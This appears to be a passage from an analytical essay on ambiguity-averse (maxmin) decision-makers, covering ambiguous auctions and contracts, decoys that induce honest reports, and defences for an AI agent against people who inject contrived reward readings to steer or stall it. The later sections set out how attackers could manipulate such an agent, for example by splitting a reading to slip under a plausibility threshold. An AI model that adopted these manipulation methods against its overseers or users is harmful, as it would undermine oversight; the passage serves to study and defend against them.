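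If a maxmin buyer who values the object at $80 claims that it is worth only $10, the worst-case gain is zero, the same as from telling the truth, because 10 could be the blacklisted number. If buyers tell the truth, the seller earns at least $49.50 on average. An expected-utility buyer who thinks every number is equally likely to be on the blacklist would claim $1 and expect to gain about $78.

The seller would rather blacklist 1 than 100, because losing a $1 sale costs the least. A buyer who worked this out would claim $2. The seller must therefore make blacklisting any number equally profitable, for example by giving small refunds.

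In an earlier version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues found that the seller's share of the gains from trade grows with the number of possible buyer types, and that in the limit the seller takes everything. Bose and Renou (2014), in *Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices*, show more generally that a designer who passes ambiguous messages between people can achieve some outcomes that would otherwise fail because people would have a reason to lie. This can work even if the people face no ambiguity beforehand. A 2011 version shows that such messages can let a monopolist take all of its customers' gains.

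Paul Dütting and co-authors have studied the same idea in contracts. Suppose an employer can afford only one of two tests of a worker's output. Honest work costs the worker 5 and passes either test. Two shortcuts cost 1 each, and each passes only one test. If the employer announces that it will choose the test with a fair coin, a shortcut passes half the time, so the employer must pay more than 8 to make honest work more attractive. If the employer hides how it chooses, a maxmin worker sees that either shortcut might earn nothing, and will work honestly for little more than 5.

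The worker can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to choose between the two shortcuts. This earns half the wage on average, less 1, whichever test the employer uses, so the employer must again pay more than 8. Dütting and co-authors prove that ambiguous contracts have no advantage when the worker can randomise. Randomising also helps the buyer with the $80 valuation, since a random claim between $1 and $10 gets the object at least 90% of the time, whichever number is blacklisted.

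A designer can therefore protect a machine from such schemes by letting it commit to random choices. But a maxmin agent that can do this will also toss a coin between X and Y instead of choosing D.

### Decoys that encourage honesty

Deliberate ambiguity can also serve a good purpose. In *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (Zhang, Parasnis and Amin, 2026), a planner sets prices or subsidies for a network of firms and needs to know their private preferences among activities. The planner asks one firm at a time, and a firm may lie to move the prices in its favour. Whether it gains by overstating or understating its preferences depends on its position in the network, which it doesn't know.

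The planner follows short random paths through the network and uses what it learns to adjust the prices. Before a firm reports, the planner sends it several summaries of these paths and says that only one is genuine. One decoy makes overstating look like a loss, and another does the same for understating. Telling the truth neither gains nor loses the firm anything under any of the summaries, so a maxmin firm reports almost truthfully. Firms that average the summaries into one belief, or look only at the best case, still lie.

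The proof covers firms that scale their whole report up or down within known limits. If the limits are too wide for the decoys, even a maxmin firm may gain by a large enough lie. Still, the result suggests that building ambiguity aversion into a machine might let an overseer keep it honest without paying it or checking every answer. The same method would work for anyone else who can send the machine decoys, and they may want something other than honesty.

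### Defences

The designer could let only a few named people add readings. A stranger then can't block X by mentioning an unlikely meaning of the reward, but a patient who notices a real mistake can't stop the agent either. A compromise is to let anyone trigger a short pause while one of the named people reviews the new reading. The agent would need a limit on pauses, or one determined person could keep it idle. The reviewer must also judge whether the reading is plausible enough to include, so this defence still depends on a judgement of probability, made by a human instead of the machine.

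Restricting who may add readings does not protect an agent from ambiguous reports, because the drug company never asked the doctor to consider a new reading. An agent needs a fixed plan to resist such reports.

The agent could also use a plausibility threshold. If it ignores every reading with a weight below 1%, nobody can use a one-in-a-million reading to control it. But this requires weights, and an attacker can exploit how the agent counts readings. Suppose the happiness reading has a weight of 5%, and someone persuades the agent to split it into ten versions weighted 0.5% each. All ten fall below the threshold, so the agent ignores happiness and does X. Plain maxmin is immune to this trick.

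Cohen and Hutter's method, which keeps the most probable candidates until their combined weight passes a threshold, is harder to manipulate. If the smile reading has the other 95% of the weight and the threshold is 97%, the agent keeps the happiness reading when it is whole and five of its versions when it is split.

The designer could also cap the influence of a new reading. The agent would then consider every weight for it from zero up to, say, 10%, rather than up to 100%. In the choice between X and D, X then has a worst case of 8.6 and the agent still chooses it. The reading that made D worth −5 also no longer changes the agent's choice, because D's worst case falls only to 1.3, while X and Y stay at −4. However, a correct warning about happiness has no effect either unless someone raises the cap above 57%. An expected-utility agent would switch to D at the same probability, so the cap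 acts like a prior in that choice.

**Measuring from the default.** Measuring every payoff relative to D solved the problem of where to set each reward's zero, and it also stops anyone from making D look bad. On the reading meant to drive the agent off D, X and Y are each worth 5, but their worst cases are still −6, so the agent stays with D. However, this makes useful acts easier to block, since an enemy needs only one reading on which an act is worse than D. The method therefore suits an agent whose enemies want it to do something reckless, but not one whose enemies want it to do nothing.

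**Comparing shortfalls.** An agent that uses minimax regret still chooses X over D despite the happiness reading, because X falls short of the best act by at most 6 and D by at most 8. But an attacker can invent a reading on which X is worse than D by more than 8. To prevent this, the designer would have to limit how large the payoffs on a new reading can be, and a limit strict enough to exclude invented disasters may also exclude real ones.

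The agent could also consider who suggested a reading and why. Suppose an expected-utility agent gives the happiness reading a probability of 10%, then receives a message supporting that reading. An honest user would send such a message 90% of the time if the reading were right and 5% of the time if it were wrong. The message raises the probability to about 67%, so the agent switches from X to D.

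Now suppose there is an even chance that a rival company is watching, and that it would send the message whether or not the reading were right. The probability then rises only to about 17%, and the agent continues with X. A maxmin agent that adds the reading to its set chooses D in both cases. To do better, it would need to estimate how often rivals send such messages, which requires a prior about people's motives. The designer may have better grounds for this prior than for any prior over the readings, since records of past messages are evidence about who sends false ones.
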